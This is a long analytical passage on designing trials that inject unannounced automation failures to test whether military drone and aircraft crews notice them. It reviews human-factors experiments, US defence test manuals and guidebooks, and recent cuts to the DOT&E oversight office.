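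These lessons come from experience, not from experiments that compared a convincing scenario with a careless one, so nobody knows how much each precaution helps. Testers can get some idea by asking people at the rehearsals whether anything seemed odd and, if so, what they thought had caused it.

### Stakes and participants

Crews know that losing a simulated drone has no real consequences, and Bürki-Cohen calls the resulting attitude the "simulator mindset". To weaken it, Bürki-Cohen suggests that crews wear headsets and harnesses, and perhaps uniforms. Bürki-Cohen also suggests making engine noise as loud as in the aircraft and having instructors avoid pausing or resetting the simulation. These measures make a session feel more like a flight, but they don't add any danger.

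It is hard to say whether low stakes raise or lower the miss rate. People may check less carefully when a mistake has no consequences, or they may think more clearly without fear. Testers could raise the stakes by telling crews that their commanders will see the results, and the researchers in the startle experiment suggest evaluation and observation by peers as ways to increase stress. But crews who know someone is judging them may also expect trouble more than they would on an ordinary night shift, and so watch the automation more closely.

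The participants may also differ from the people who will use the system. Test crews are available and know the equipment, but they are used to things going wrong. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events*, compared how test pilots and airline pilots handled wind shear and unreliable airspeed readings. They concluded that airline pilots still need to practise flying by hand. The 737 MAX's designers and test pilots made a related mistake when they expected airline crews to recognise a trim fault that many other alarms obscured.

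A trial with young students would probably exaggerate the disruption a surprise causes. In the startle experiment, pilots with more flight hours slowed down less on the number task after an event (a correlation of −0.60). Age had almost the same correlation, so the data can't separate age from experience. Landman and colleagues' airline pilots also scored well below the norm on a questionnaire about how anxious they generally are, so the general public may be a poor substitute for them.

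Participants should therefore come from the units that will use the system, have typical experience and, if possible, be tested during their normal working hours. If only test crews are available and they miss the drift, ordinary crews may well miss it too, but if they catch it, the testers still need to repeat the test with ordinary crews.

### The costs of concealment

#### Consent and debriefing

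People can't give fully informed consent to an event they don't know about. As a safeguard, an ethics committee usually reviews the hidden event in advance. Participants then agree to the general risks, may stop at any time, and get a full explanation afterwards. Landman and colleagues obtained written consent and their research institute's approval for an experiment whose announced second half never took place.

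A consent form can honestly say that some events will be unannounced, but this tells participants to expect something. The warning reduces surprise less if every participant in every trial signs the same form, including those who will have only routine runs. Giving participants a false purpose, as Newman and Quam did with their pilots, preserves surprise better but is harder to justify, because it misleads them instead of only withholding information.

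Debriefing can't affect a surprise that is already over, but it makes the crew much less useful for another trial. It is still necessary, because a crew that lost its drone may blame itself or stop trusting the real map unless it learns that the testers caused the error. If an organisation often deceives its crews, they may also start to look for a trick in every trial.

#### Word spreading between crews

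Crews from the same unit talk to each other about their work. In the formula above, each crew that has heard about the drift increases the share that expects it.

Testers usually protect surprise by separating participants while they wait, asking everyone to keep the details secret, and scheduling the sessions close together. In the stall experiment, pilots came in pairs, and one waited in a different room while the other flew. The request for secrecy should come after the session, because asking beforehand would suggest that there is a secret.

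Testers can also postpone the full debriefing until the last crew has finished. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows this but recommends an explanation as soon as each person's participation ends. The delay is easier to defend in a week-long trial than in a six-month one, and an upset crew should get its explanation at once. To check for leaks, testers can ask each crew what it had heard and compare the miss rates of early and late crews, but with only 12 crews this comparison will reveal only a very large leak.

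#### Failures in live flight

Newman's accidental misalignment showed that a false display can lead a pilot into real danger. The usual safeguard is a safety pilot who knows about the failure, has reliable instruments and can take control. Testers also set limits, such as a minimum height, at which they end the event.

A safety pilot lowers the stakes, because the participant knows that someone else can save the aircraft. But a safety pilot who is aboard every flight and behaves the same way each time need not give the failure away. Safety limits can also end a run before the participant notices the failure. If testers stop a run after 90 seconds because the aircraft is too low, they should record the time to notice as "more than 90 seconds", since calling it a miss assumes that the participant would never have noticed.

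A drone has nobody on board, but it can still hit people or other aircraft. A second ground station can track its true position and take over if the drone leaves an empty area set aside for the test. Falsifying only the crew's map would avoid the remaining risk but would give the crew an easier problem. A slow drift inside a large empty area is more realistic, though it leaves less time before the drone reaches the boundary.

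#### Live weapons

An unannounced failure is hardest to justify when the crew controls a live weapon. If the failure makes a friendly vehicle look like a target and the crew doesn't notice, they could kill someone. The obvious safeguards are a simulated or inert weapon, a lock that the software under test can't override, and a safety officer who knows about the event and can stop the run.

The crew will usually know that the weapon is harmless, so a decision to fire is less serious than usual. Extra safety staff on the day of the failure would also warn the crew to expect something. Testers can remove that clue by taking the same precautions on every run, but they can't make the decision as serious as a real one without making the trial dangerous. One compromise is to stage the failure in a simulator or with inert weapons and use live firings only for planned, routine behaviour. The testers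 then never observe how a crew with a live weapon responds to a surprise, and have to infer it from the two kinds of run.

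## What military experiments with injected failures have found

Researchers working for the armed forces have often made automation fail while people were doing a military task. Most varied the automation's reliability, giving participants an aid that was wrong, say, a quarter of the time and measuring how well they worked with it. A few instead used an aid that was right until it failed once, by surprise. Both methods produce a miss rate, but participants facing a surprise failure have little reason to suspect the aid, whereas those in the reliability experiments know that it makes mistakes.

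In a 2002 literature review, *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, Wickens and Xu distinguished the harm done by an aid's first failure from the harm done by later ones. They also found that an aid's reliability was only weakly related to how much it helped when it was right and how much harm it did when it was wrong. A reliability figure such as 90% is therefore a poor guide to how a crew will handle the aid's first mistake.

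It matters whether the failures in each military experiment were rare and unannounced, or frequent and briefed to participants beforehand. A drone crew with a dependable system faces rare, unannounced failures, but most of the experiments used frequent ones.

### One miss and one false alarm in 40 minutes

The clearest test of rare failures is *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), which comes mainly from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In the study, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm.

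With 73 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who overlook such a miss is about 54% to 76%. Even 54% would be alarming for a system that depends on its operator to catch errors.

Participants who missed the failures trusted the automation more afterwards, while those who noticed them trusted it less. People who miss a failure probably count it as another success. Operators in the field may therefore trust a system partly because they have missed some of its errors.

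The researchers also tracked where participants looked. In the two minutes centred on the false alarm, people who caught it scanned in a more complex pattern than people who did not. But half of that period came after the failure, so noticing the problem may have caused the complex scanning rather than resulted from it. People who detected the failures also looked at the centre feed for longer and returned to it more often.

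The 34% may be too high or too low for a real mission. Noticing one failure would have prepared participants for the other, and so would any hint in the briefing that the feeds could fail. The 40-minute session was also short for a surveillance flight. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes military drone missions as often so monotonous that operators become tired, bored and easily distracted. Wohleber also cites a simulated target-acquisition task by Gunn and colleagues, in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings within about 32 minutes. But military operators have more training than most experimental participants and more at stake.

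### Why a 75%-reliable aid cannot show a first-failure effect

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets in simulated terrain. A cue pointed out some of the targets and was either 100% or 75% reliable. It helped participants find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. This is useful evidence about rare events because an unexpected target without a cue resembles a silent failure, but the 75% condition does not test rare events.

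Suppose a cue is wrong for one target in four, at random. On average, the first wrong cue comes at the fourth target, and 90% of participants will have met one by the eighth. From then on, they know the cue can be wrong, even if nobody warned them. A sensible participant will check it, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. The experiment therefore measures how well people adjust their checking to an aid they know is unreliable. Testers need to know this about software that is wrong every day, but the results don't show how a crew will respond when a trusted system fails for the first time.

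Averaging makes the first response even harder to see. If a participant has a probability *m*₁ of missing the first failure and *m*₂ of missing each later one, the average miss rate over *k* failures is

(*m*₁ + (*k* − 1) × *m*₂) / *k*.

If the miss rate is 66% for the first failure, as it was for the miss in the Navy experiment, and 20% for later ones, an invented figure, the average over 20 failures is about 22%. Anyone who saw only that average would underestimate the miss rate for the first failure by a factor of about three.

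Comparing the 75% aid with a perfect one shows little about how people respond when an aid they have learned to depend on gives a wrong answer. If separate groups use the two aids, the group with the perfect aid never sees a failure, and the other group is used to them. If the same people use both aids, those who start with the perfect one may be surprised after they switch, but only by the first error.

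An experimenter could still analyse each participant's first failure separately if nobody had warned participants or let them practise with a faulty aid. With 16 participants, this would give 16 observations.

One Army experiment deliberately removed the surprise of a first failure. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), participants clicked on tanks in still pictures of grassland while icons marked the tanks' supposed locations. The icons were between 25% and 100% reliable. Earlier research suggested that trust falls sharply at the first major failure, so the researchers wanted every participant to experience that drop before the measurements began. In training, each participant used a perfect aid and then one that was right only a quarter of the time. The researchers also told participants that six systems of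 differing accuracy would take turns helping them, and asked them to reset their trust after each one.

This was sensible because the researchers wanted to find out how reliable the icons had to be, and a first failure in the middle of the session would have distorted the comparison.

### What people do when failures are frequent

People can become very good at catching misses if they expect them. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment under an Army contract in which 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. On half of the 80 runs, each lasting 30 seconds, the gauge left its safe range and the students had to press a key.

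One group worked without an aid, and another had an aid that gave spoken alerts and was never wrong. The other two groups had an aid that was wrong on 32 of the 80 runs, making only false alarms in one group and only misses in the other. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each run to show whether they had responded correctly.

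Students with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it missed, while 34% of Navy participants caught their single miss. The tasks differed too much for this 61-point gap to serve as an estimate of the effect of surprise. The students had only one gauge to watch, and a failure stayed visible for at least 18 seconds. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if experience and forewarning matter.

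There was hardly any gap for false alarms. The students rejected about 65% of them, and 67% of the Navy participants caught theirs. Perhaps surprise matters less for false alarms because the alarm prompts people to check, whereas after a miss they have to look without a prompt.

On average, the two groups of students with faulty aids followed the moving target less accurately than the group with no aid, because they put more effort into watching the gauge. A crew that has learned to expect failures may likewise catch more of them but do the rest of its job less well.

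*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) describes an experiment with 24 students at the US Army Research Laboratory. Each student acted as the gunner in a simulated armoured vehicle while operating a ground robot and answering spoken questions. An aid indicated the direction of enemy soldiers with an icon on the screen and vibrations from a belt.

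Every student did three 15-minute runs, each with ten enemy soldiers to find. For half the students, the aid indicated all ten but also gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it gave no false alarms but indicated only two of the ten. They found the following shares of the enemy soldiers:

| What the student did with the robot | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watched its video while it drove itself | 78% | 61% |
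| Also examined still images and marked targets on a map | 55% | 53% |
| Steered it by hand and marked targets on a map | 64% | 50% |

Students whose aid indicated every enemy still overlooked many. In the researchers' previous experiment, people with a perfectly reliable aid had found more than 80% of enemies. Students whose aid indicated only two of the ten enemies found five or six, so they must have searched for the others themselves.

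The averages combine two groups of students who did better with different aids. Students who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention did better with the miss-prone aid, apparently because they searched for targets without waiting for it to alert them. Students who rated themselves as poor at this did better with the aid that gave false alarms. They seem to have kept depending on the miss-prone aid even though it missed eight targets in every run. This pattern suggests that repeated failures do not make everyone more careful, but it is tentative because only 12 students used each aid.

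The largest of the Navy experiments, reported in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), varied reliability within the same session. Its 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They were worse at detecting failures when the workload was high, but reliability had little effect on detection, and they divided their attention about equally among the displays. The researchers concluded that people tend to trust or distrust a set of displays as a whole.

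Participants had seen another display fail much more often than the 95% display, so their results with the 95% display may not show how people respond when failures are rare. If the three reliability levels were equally common, the automation was wrong about one time in six overall. Their experience of frequent failures may explain why the result differs from that of an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, summarised by Gawron, in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable.

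One unreliable aid can therefore make operators less surprised by a failure in another. If a drone crew's vehicle-detection software makes mistakes all day, the crew may also watch the drone's navigation more closely, and the trial will underestimate how often crews miss a navigation failure. If the software will make as many mistakes in service, the trial should keep those mistakes. If the finished version will be much better, testers could use a simulated version that performs as well as the finished one is expected to.

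### Whether misses or false alarms are worse

In both Navy experiments, people had more trouble detecting misses than false alarms. Foroughi and colleagues found that participants overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. In the experiment with only two failures, the ratio was 2 to 1 (66% versus 33%).

The Army-funded experiments, by contrast, seem to show that false alarms do more harm than misses. Monfort and colleagues found that icons wrongly placed over houses harmed performance more than missing icons did. Dixon and colleagues found that students were worse at telling real failures from normal readings when the automation gave false alarms than when it missed failures.

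The Navy and Army results are compatible because they measure different things. The Navy figures measure how often people notice that the automation is wrong, while the Army figures measure how well people do the whole task when the automation is often wrong. Checking a single false alarm may take only a few seconds, but a single miss can mean losing the target. When errors are frequent, however, a false icon draws the person's attention to the wrong place, while a missing one only leaves them to search unaided.

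Human-factors researchers use "compliance" for acting when an aid raises an alarm and "reliance" for carrying on with other work when it is silent. Dixon and colleagues found that misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. Students who had heard many false alarms apparently checked the gauge more even when no alarm sounded.

Testers who can inject only one event will usually learn more from a miss than from a false alarm, because a single false alarm can't show whether crews begin to ignore alarms.

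### Students and trained personnel

Few of these experiments tested military personnel. Chen and Terrence used students, as did Dixon and colleagues. Monfort and colleagues analysed data from 83 students and 57 paid online workers. They argued that they didn't need soldiers because their task tested simple visual perception and used a picture of a tank instead of a military symbol.

Testing students is reasonable for measuring how strongly an icon attracts the eye, but it is less convincing for measuring responses to a first failure, which depend on what people expect from their equipment. Soldiers who have spent years with unreliable radios may distrust a new aid from the start, while those who have used a dependable system every day may rely on it more than any student could learn to in an hour.

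None of these military experiments gave students and service personnel the same task, so they can't show how much training helps. The closest comparison comes from civilian research on engine monitoring by Parasuraman and colleagues. According to Gawron, pilots who supervised automation in that research detected fewer than 60% of malfunctions, compared with fewer than 40% for other participants. Experience probably helped, but if trained operators had a 20-point advantage in the Navy's experiment with two failures, nearly half would still overlook the miss.

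Professionals have reason to worry about silent failures too. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a series of studies with subject-matter experts, began with drone operators' difficulty monitoring their aircraft's condition. While flying the mission, they had to remember to check the readings repeatedly and compare them by hand with the manufacturer's checklist. The researchers identified this as the operators' main attention problem and tested a form with orange and red fault indicators. Such indicators alert operators to a failure, so they no longer have to remember to look for it, but can't help with faults the system doesn't detect.

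### Uncrewed wingmen and AI aids

Several air forces want fighter pilots to supervise uncrewed aircraft that fly beside them. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots each made 24 observations of simulated drones, some reliable and some not. They monitored four drones at a time for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. The presence of an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust.

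The participants were the people who would use such aircraft, but their task included looking for errors, so an error was unlikely to surprise them much. Reported trust is also a poor measure of whether pilots detect errors. A pilot whose reported trust has not changed might still watch a suspect drone more carefully, as the Berlin students did with their aid, or might miss its next error.

Pilots have since supervised real drones in flight. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) reports a training event in Florida in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. The event demonstrated that crewed and semi-autonomous aircraft could work together in an air combat scenario. It was not designed to study failures, and even if one had been injected, two pilots could have provided only two first responses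 to it.

Schulze and colleagues propose an AI aid for judging threats at sea. It models how experts make decisions and uses the features of each situation to estimate how far a person should rely on it. If such an aid gives a low reliability estimate before an error, the operator has some warning. Testers can therefore learn more by injecting a wrong assessment with a high estimate, because the operator then has to overrule both.

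### How much of the evidence concerns rare failures

Only one of the seven experiments with reported results clearly tested rare failures:

| Experiment | Participants | Errors by the automation | Experience or warning of failures | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibley and colleagues | 73 people | Two in 40 minutes | No failure earlier in the run | Rare |
| Foroughi and colleagues | 96 people | 5%, 15% or 30%, depending on the display | Frequent failures on other displays | Frequent |
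| Yeh and Wickens | 16 military personnel | None, or 25% of cues | Repeated wrong cues in the 75% condition | Frequent |
| Chen and Terrence | 24 students | Eight in each 15-minute run | Repeated failures in every run | Frequent |
| Dixon and colleagues | 32 students | 32 in 80 runs for half the students | Warned which kind of error to expect | Frequent and briefed |
| Monfort and colleagues | 140 students and online workers | Up to 75% of markings | Warned, and practised with a bad aid | Frequent and briefed |
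| Fighter-pilot experiment described by PsyPost | Experienced fighter pilots | Some drones unreliable across 24 observations | Had to look for errors | Frequent and briefed |

Failures were also frequent in the experiments on drone crews with a supposed software teammate. Like the Navy experiment, Army-funded work by Merlo, Wickens and Yeh in 1999 studied a first failure, in this case of a target cue, but such experiments are scarce.

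Excluding the fighter pilots, 73 of the 381 participants in the table (19%) encountered rare failures. The imbalance is far greater when counting errors, since those 73 participants encountered 146 in total, while the 140 people in the experiment with tank icons encountered more than 11,000, excluding errors during training.

The experiments also do not separate the effect of rarity from the effect of warning. Where failures were frequent, participants had either been warned or soon learned from experience that the automation could fail, so it is unclear how much a warning alone would help with a failure that happens once. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the Navy's 40-minute task with a single miss and telling half of them beforehand that the automation would fail at some point. If the warning raised detection from 34% to 54%, they would need about 96 people in each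 group for an 80% chance of finding the difference.

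## What US defence test rules and guidebooks ask for

Official tests of new military systems could supply some of the missing evidence on rare failures, because they use service crews and realistic missions. Developmental testing continues throughout a system's development and checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and contract, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Operational testing examines the tactics and working methods that typical users would adopt when using the system on realistic missions.

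Four US documents bear most directly on automation that people supervise. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing covers how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The department also published two guidebooks for developmental testers in 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. The AI guidebook summarises the fourth document, 2024 guidance on human-systems integration from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

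The manual requires testers to evaluate how users react to unexpected behaviour, and the guidebooks recommend tests with sensor failures and other off-nominal conditions. But neither the manual nor the guidebooks' advice on failures and operators specifies how many unannounced events to include, tells testers to conceal them from crews, or asks for a separate measure of the first failure a crew encounters.

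The documents also differ in force and scope:

| Document | Kind of testing | Binding | Systems left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Operational and live-fire | Yes | Reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types |
| AI guidebook | Developmental | No | Systems whose only AI consists of hand-written rules |
| Autonomy guidebook | Developmental | No | Decision aids that do not physically act, and automation of tasks in human-operated systems |

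(In reinforcement learning, software learns a strategy from how well its choices turn out.)

These exclusions separate parts of a system that a crew supervises together. In the invented drone trial, the software that draws boxes around vehicles is a decision aid, so the autonomy guidebook doesn't cover it. If the logic that switches a drone from "follow" to "hold" uses hand-written rules, the AI guidebook offers little guidance on it. Yet the crew sees both on the same screens, and the Navy's experiments suggest that people trust or distrust a set of displays as a whole. The autonomy guidebook also excludes most of the automation in the experiments on first failures, from diagnostic advice to autopilots.

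The manual does not cover assistants built on large language models, but one of its examples of a system leaving its expected bounds is "hallucinations", a fault usually associated with generative AI.

### What operational testers must do

The manual lists what test agencies must evaluate when they judge whether a system is effective and suitable. The list includes:

- how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope
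- whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react so as to prevent unintended results
- how effective the human-machine team is

The overall test strategy must include simulation to help test rare and dangerous conditions, and a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must link the live system to simulations so they can explore failures and degraded states safely. Their detailed plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected bounds, and must rank test cases by priority.

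The second item in the list comes closest to requiring injected events, because testers can't evaluate reactions to unexpected behaviour unless some occurs. In practice, they have to stage it, because waiting for it rarely works for the failures that matter most. If a serious failure happened once in 1,000 runs, the drone trial's 480 runs would have a 38% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰), and a single failure would show how only one crew responded.

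It is less clear whether testers must keep the unexpected behaviour secret from crews. "Unexpected" could mean unexpected by the crew, which would imply concealment, or unexpected by the designers. Under the second reading, a test agency could brief crews on five possible faults, inject one, time the response and reasonably report that it had met the requirement. The earlier experiments with pilots suggest that such a test would overstate how well crews perform.

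The manual is much stricter about secrecy when testing the machine than when testing the crew. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developers. The set must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. These rules exist because a model's score on familiar examples is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. The same reasoning applies to a crew that knows which failure is coming, but the manual has no matching rule for crews.

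The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Eye tracking and separate times for noticing and responding would qualify, so nothing in the manual would prevent a test agency from running a proper surprise trial.

A separate directive, summarised in the AI guidebook, adds conditions for autonomous weapons. Before formal development begins, reviewers must verify that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible adversary action. The design must also let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A test of that judgement would be more convincing if the weapon sometimes proposed a wrong target without warning, but the guidebook's summary leaves the choice of test to the programme.

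### Failure path testing

The method in the autonomy guidebook whose name most resembles event injection is failure path testing. A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error or an unwanted outcome. In outline, the method works like this:

1. The testers identify sequences that could make the system fail. Examples include a lost network connection, a shortage of memory, two processes using the same data at once, and an incorrect action by a user.
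2. They cause or simulate each one, often by feeding the software invalid or unexpected input.
3. They check how the system handles the failure. It should give a suitable error message, record what happened, recover by retrying or using a fallback, and lose functions gradually instead of collapsing.
4. They automate the tests where possible and repeat them after each change to the code.
5. They document each failure, with its cause and the steps needed to reproduce it, and look for patterns.

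This is a form of software fault injection, and it does not involve operators who are unaware of the faults to come. User mistakes are one kind of bad input, which a program can generate, and users should receive error messages they can understand. The method does not measure whether anyone notices a message or how long they take to act on it.

In a failure path test of the drone's data link, testers would cut the link and check that the drone switched to "hold", changed the label on the screen and logged the event. The drone would pass if it did all three, but a crew could still miss the small label and lose the truck it was following. Testers would do well to run this test before injecting a link failure in a trial with a crew, because the trial's results are hard to interpret if the drone doesn't respond to the failure as designed.

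The department warns that the method can miss faults that are not immediately apparent. One example is a slow drift in a drone's position, which a person may have to catch.

The guidebook does use the word "off-nominal" in its advice on testing AI models. Test cases should cover nominal and off-nominal scenarios, including unexpected inputs, sensor failures and adversarial attacks. But these cases are meant to evaluate the model's resilience, so a sensor failure tests the software's response, not the crew's.

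### Looking for the edge automatically

Boundary testing, another of the autonomy guidebook's methods, uses a computer to search a simulation for conditions in which the system's behaviour changes rapidly. A related search looks for outliers, results far from the usual pattern. Both help testers choose real-world tests, if the simulation represents the system well enough.

This search is a low-effort way to choose the fog level or drift speed for an injected-event trial. It finds the conditions where the software starts to fail, but the crew and software together may start to fail under different conditions. A good crew may keep finding vehicles well after the software starts to fail, while a crew that trusts the software may do worse than it would have unaided.

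A machine-learning model may not have a single boundary where its performance becomes unacceptable. According to the AI guidebook, engineers know that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but usually no theory predicts where a learned model's behaviour will do the same. Its unacceptable results may be scattered throughout the conditions it was built for. The department calls a model brittle if a very small change in input can sharply change its output. This definition is narrower than one that covers the collapse of a whole human-machine system.

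Testers who inject problems only in thick fog may never see a failure that occurs in clear weather when a shadow falls across a truck. Standard statistical test designs may also miss it, because they assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested conditions. The department therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers can use each result to choose the next test.

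Testers can't search this way with crews, so a sensible compromise is to search with the software alone, choose the worst realistic case, and give it to every crew without warning.

### Alerts, handovers and silent failures

The autonomy guidebook classifies systems by the person's role. It applies "human-in-the-loop" to systems whose recommendations a person uses to make decisions, rather than to trials with real operators. A drone that acts by itself under supervision is a "human-on-the-loop" system. Tests of human-on-the-loop systems should cover how well the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and how effectively people respond.

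In the earlier formula for the joint system, these are *a*, the share of events that set off an alarm, and *r*, the share of alarms that the crew handles correctly. The recommendation leaves out *n*, the share of silent events that the crew catches unaided. With the earlier invented values of 0.8 for *a* and 0.98 for *r*, testers who followed only this advice would learn that the joint system handles at least 78% of events, but nothing about the 20% that set off no alarm.

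The guidebook's broader advice could help to fill this gap. It recommends measuring operators' situation awareness, response times and communication, accounting for stress, workload and fatigue, and setting clear rules for handing control between people and machines. But the department concedes that these methods assume fairly predictable human responses, which may not hold under stress. The assumption is especially likely to be wrong when operators first experience an automation failure.

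The AI guidebook addresses the problem more directly in its discussion of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a learned model during operation and switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative when the model's output can't be trusted. When the alternative is a person, testers need to verify that attention, fatigue, response time and bias will not cause problems when the system is used as intended.

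Such a person may have nothing to do for hours before suddenly having to take over, so their first handover should be measured separately. Testers also have two events to inject. In the first, the monitor works, the person receives an alert, and the test measures the takeover. In the second, the monitor wrongly continues to treat the model as reliable, so the person receives no alert and the test measures whether they notice the failure. The guidebook calls for testers to verify that the monitor is reliable, but this check doesn't show what the person will do when the monitor fails.

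The department acknowledges that current methods are limited. People and machines process information so differently that people find machine errors hard to anticipate or diagnose, and measures of how well a human-machine team works together are still incomplete. A good result is also insufficient evidence because it can come from luck, as it did for the invented crew that saved its drone, so testers should find out whether the decisions behind it were sound.

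### The CDAO's advice on operators

The CDAO's guidance covers 13 topics, and the AI guidebook lists a recommended action for each. Several bear on surprise:

- **Mental models.** Evaluate how well operators can predict the system's behaviour.
- **Boundary awareness.** Evaluate what operators know about the system's limits.
- **Situation awareness.** Use measures other than operators' own reports.
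- **Trust and reliance.** Measure trust in different operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance.
- **Workload.** Measure both nominal and off-nominal workload, within safety limits.
- **Emergence.** Set aside resources for free play, in which people and machines act without a full script, and follow up any unexpected behaviour.
- **Training quality.** Assess it with representative users, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

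None of this advice is mandatory, and testers could follow most of it without staging a surprise event. A quiz would show whether a crew knows the minimum visibility for its detection software, but not whether the crew would notice when visibility fell below it.

Free play can produce surprises that no tester would have thought of. But each crew may meet a different surprise, or none, so testers can't easily estimate a miss rate. The CDAO notes that no ready-made measure of emergence exists. Free play therefore seems better for discovering events than for measuring crews' responses to them. If a dangerous mode change occurs in one crew's session, testers can inject it into later crews' sessions.

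The CDAO applies its warning about golden crews to training, but it is at least as important for an unannounced failure.

The CDAO also observes that people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, and recommends evaluating both the system and its users after the system enters service. These evaluations could detect complacency that takes longer than a two-day trial to develop.

### A real flight test, and a view from outside the US

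It is hard to find public reports of acquisition tests in which testers introduced a failure without warning the crew. Such tests may still take place, since some reports may be classified or unpublished.

The case study in the autonomy guidebook's advice on test planning describes a safety analysis from a real programme. Before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team of experts applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method set out in a 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas. The team first defines the losses it wants to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. It then looks for control actions that would be dangerous if taken, omitted, mistimed, or applied for too long or too briefly, and works out what could cause each one.

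After the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between the person and the autonomy were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the person might have been unsafe.

These findings came from analysis, so they can't show how often a pilot would have mishandled an ambiguous handover. They are still a good source of events to inject, as the control loop was for the supervisors of NASA's LADEE simulations. A simulator trial could stage the worst of these events before anyone tried them in flight.

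Outside the US rules, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, start from the blueprint of the 2024 international summit on responsible military AI, under which people remain responsible for what AI systems do. They argue that testing must involve users throughout a system's life, and that human-factors methods need adapting for systems that require monitoring after deployment. Injecting unannounced failures into trials is one way to apply the principle of human responsibility, since people can hardly take responsibility for errors they have no realistic chance of noticing.

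### What is in force, and who checks

The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, but many of its documents keep their old names. Its list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes up to July 2026 and still shows Manual 5000.101 in its original version of December 2024. The manual falls under DoD Instruction 5000.98, which replaced the operational and live-fire parts of an older instruction, 5000.89, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. Instruction 5000.89 still had a role in developmental testing in February 2026, when the department cited it as authority for *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026).

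While the manual has stayed the same, the office behind it has shrunk. This office, known as DOT&E after its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, gives the Pentagon an independent judgement of how well new weapons perform. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

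| | Before the cuts | After the cuts | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, in air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing the same review, puts the original number of posts at 126. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100. The rows of GAO's table add up to only 89, perhaps because they leave out some posts.

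The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of posts fell by a larger share. On the table's figures, the number of programmes per post rose from about 3.0 to 5.8, and was still about 3.8 after the partial recovery. This is a rough measure of workload, since some staff do other work. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

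The cuts did not change the manual's requirements, but they made it less likely that an independent reader will question how a programme meets them. Programmes on the oversight list must submit their operational test plans to DOT&E for review and approval. A reviewer with time and some knowledge of human factors might ask why a plan evaluates reactions to unexpected behaviour with a questionnaire, or with a crew that has already seen the fault. Programmes that have left the list may never be asked.

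Fast-track programmes are a particular concern. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of a streamlined route for fielding new capabilities. GAO has since asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that this oversight happens. In a December 2025 review, GAO had also recommended that the department revise its test policies to require ongoing input from end users. The department accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one.

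GAO also asks whether the department needs its own repository for digital test data, which DOT&E now keeps in a contractor-managed one. Such a repository could also hold crews' first responses to rare failures, pooled across trials, if each test report stated whether the crew had been warned and whether it had already seen something go wrong. Testers could record both facts with very little effort, even in trials too small to support many conclusions on their own.
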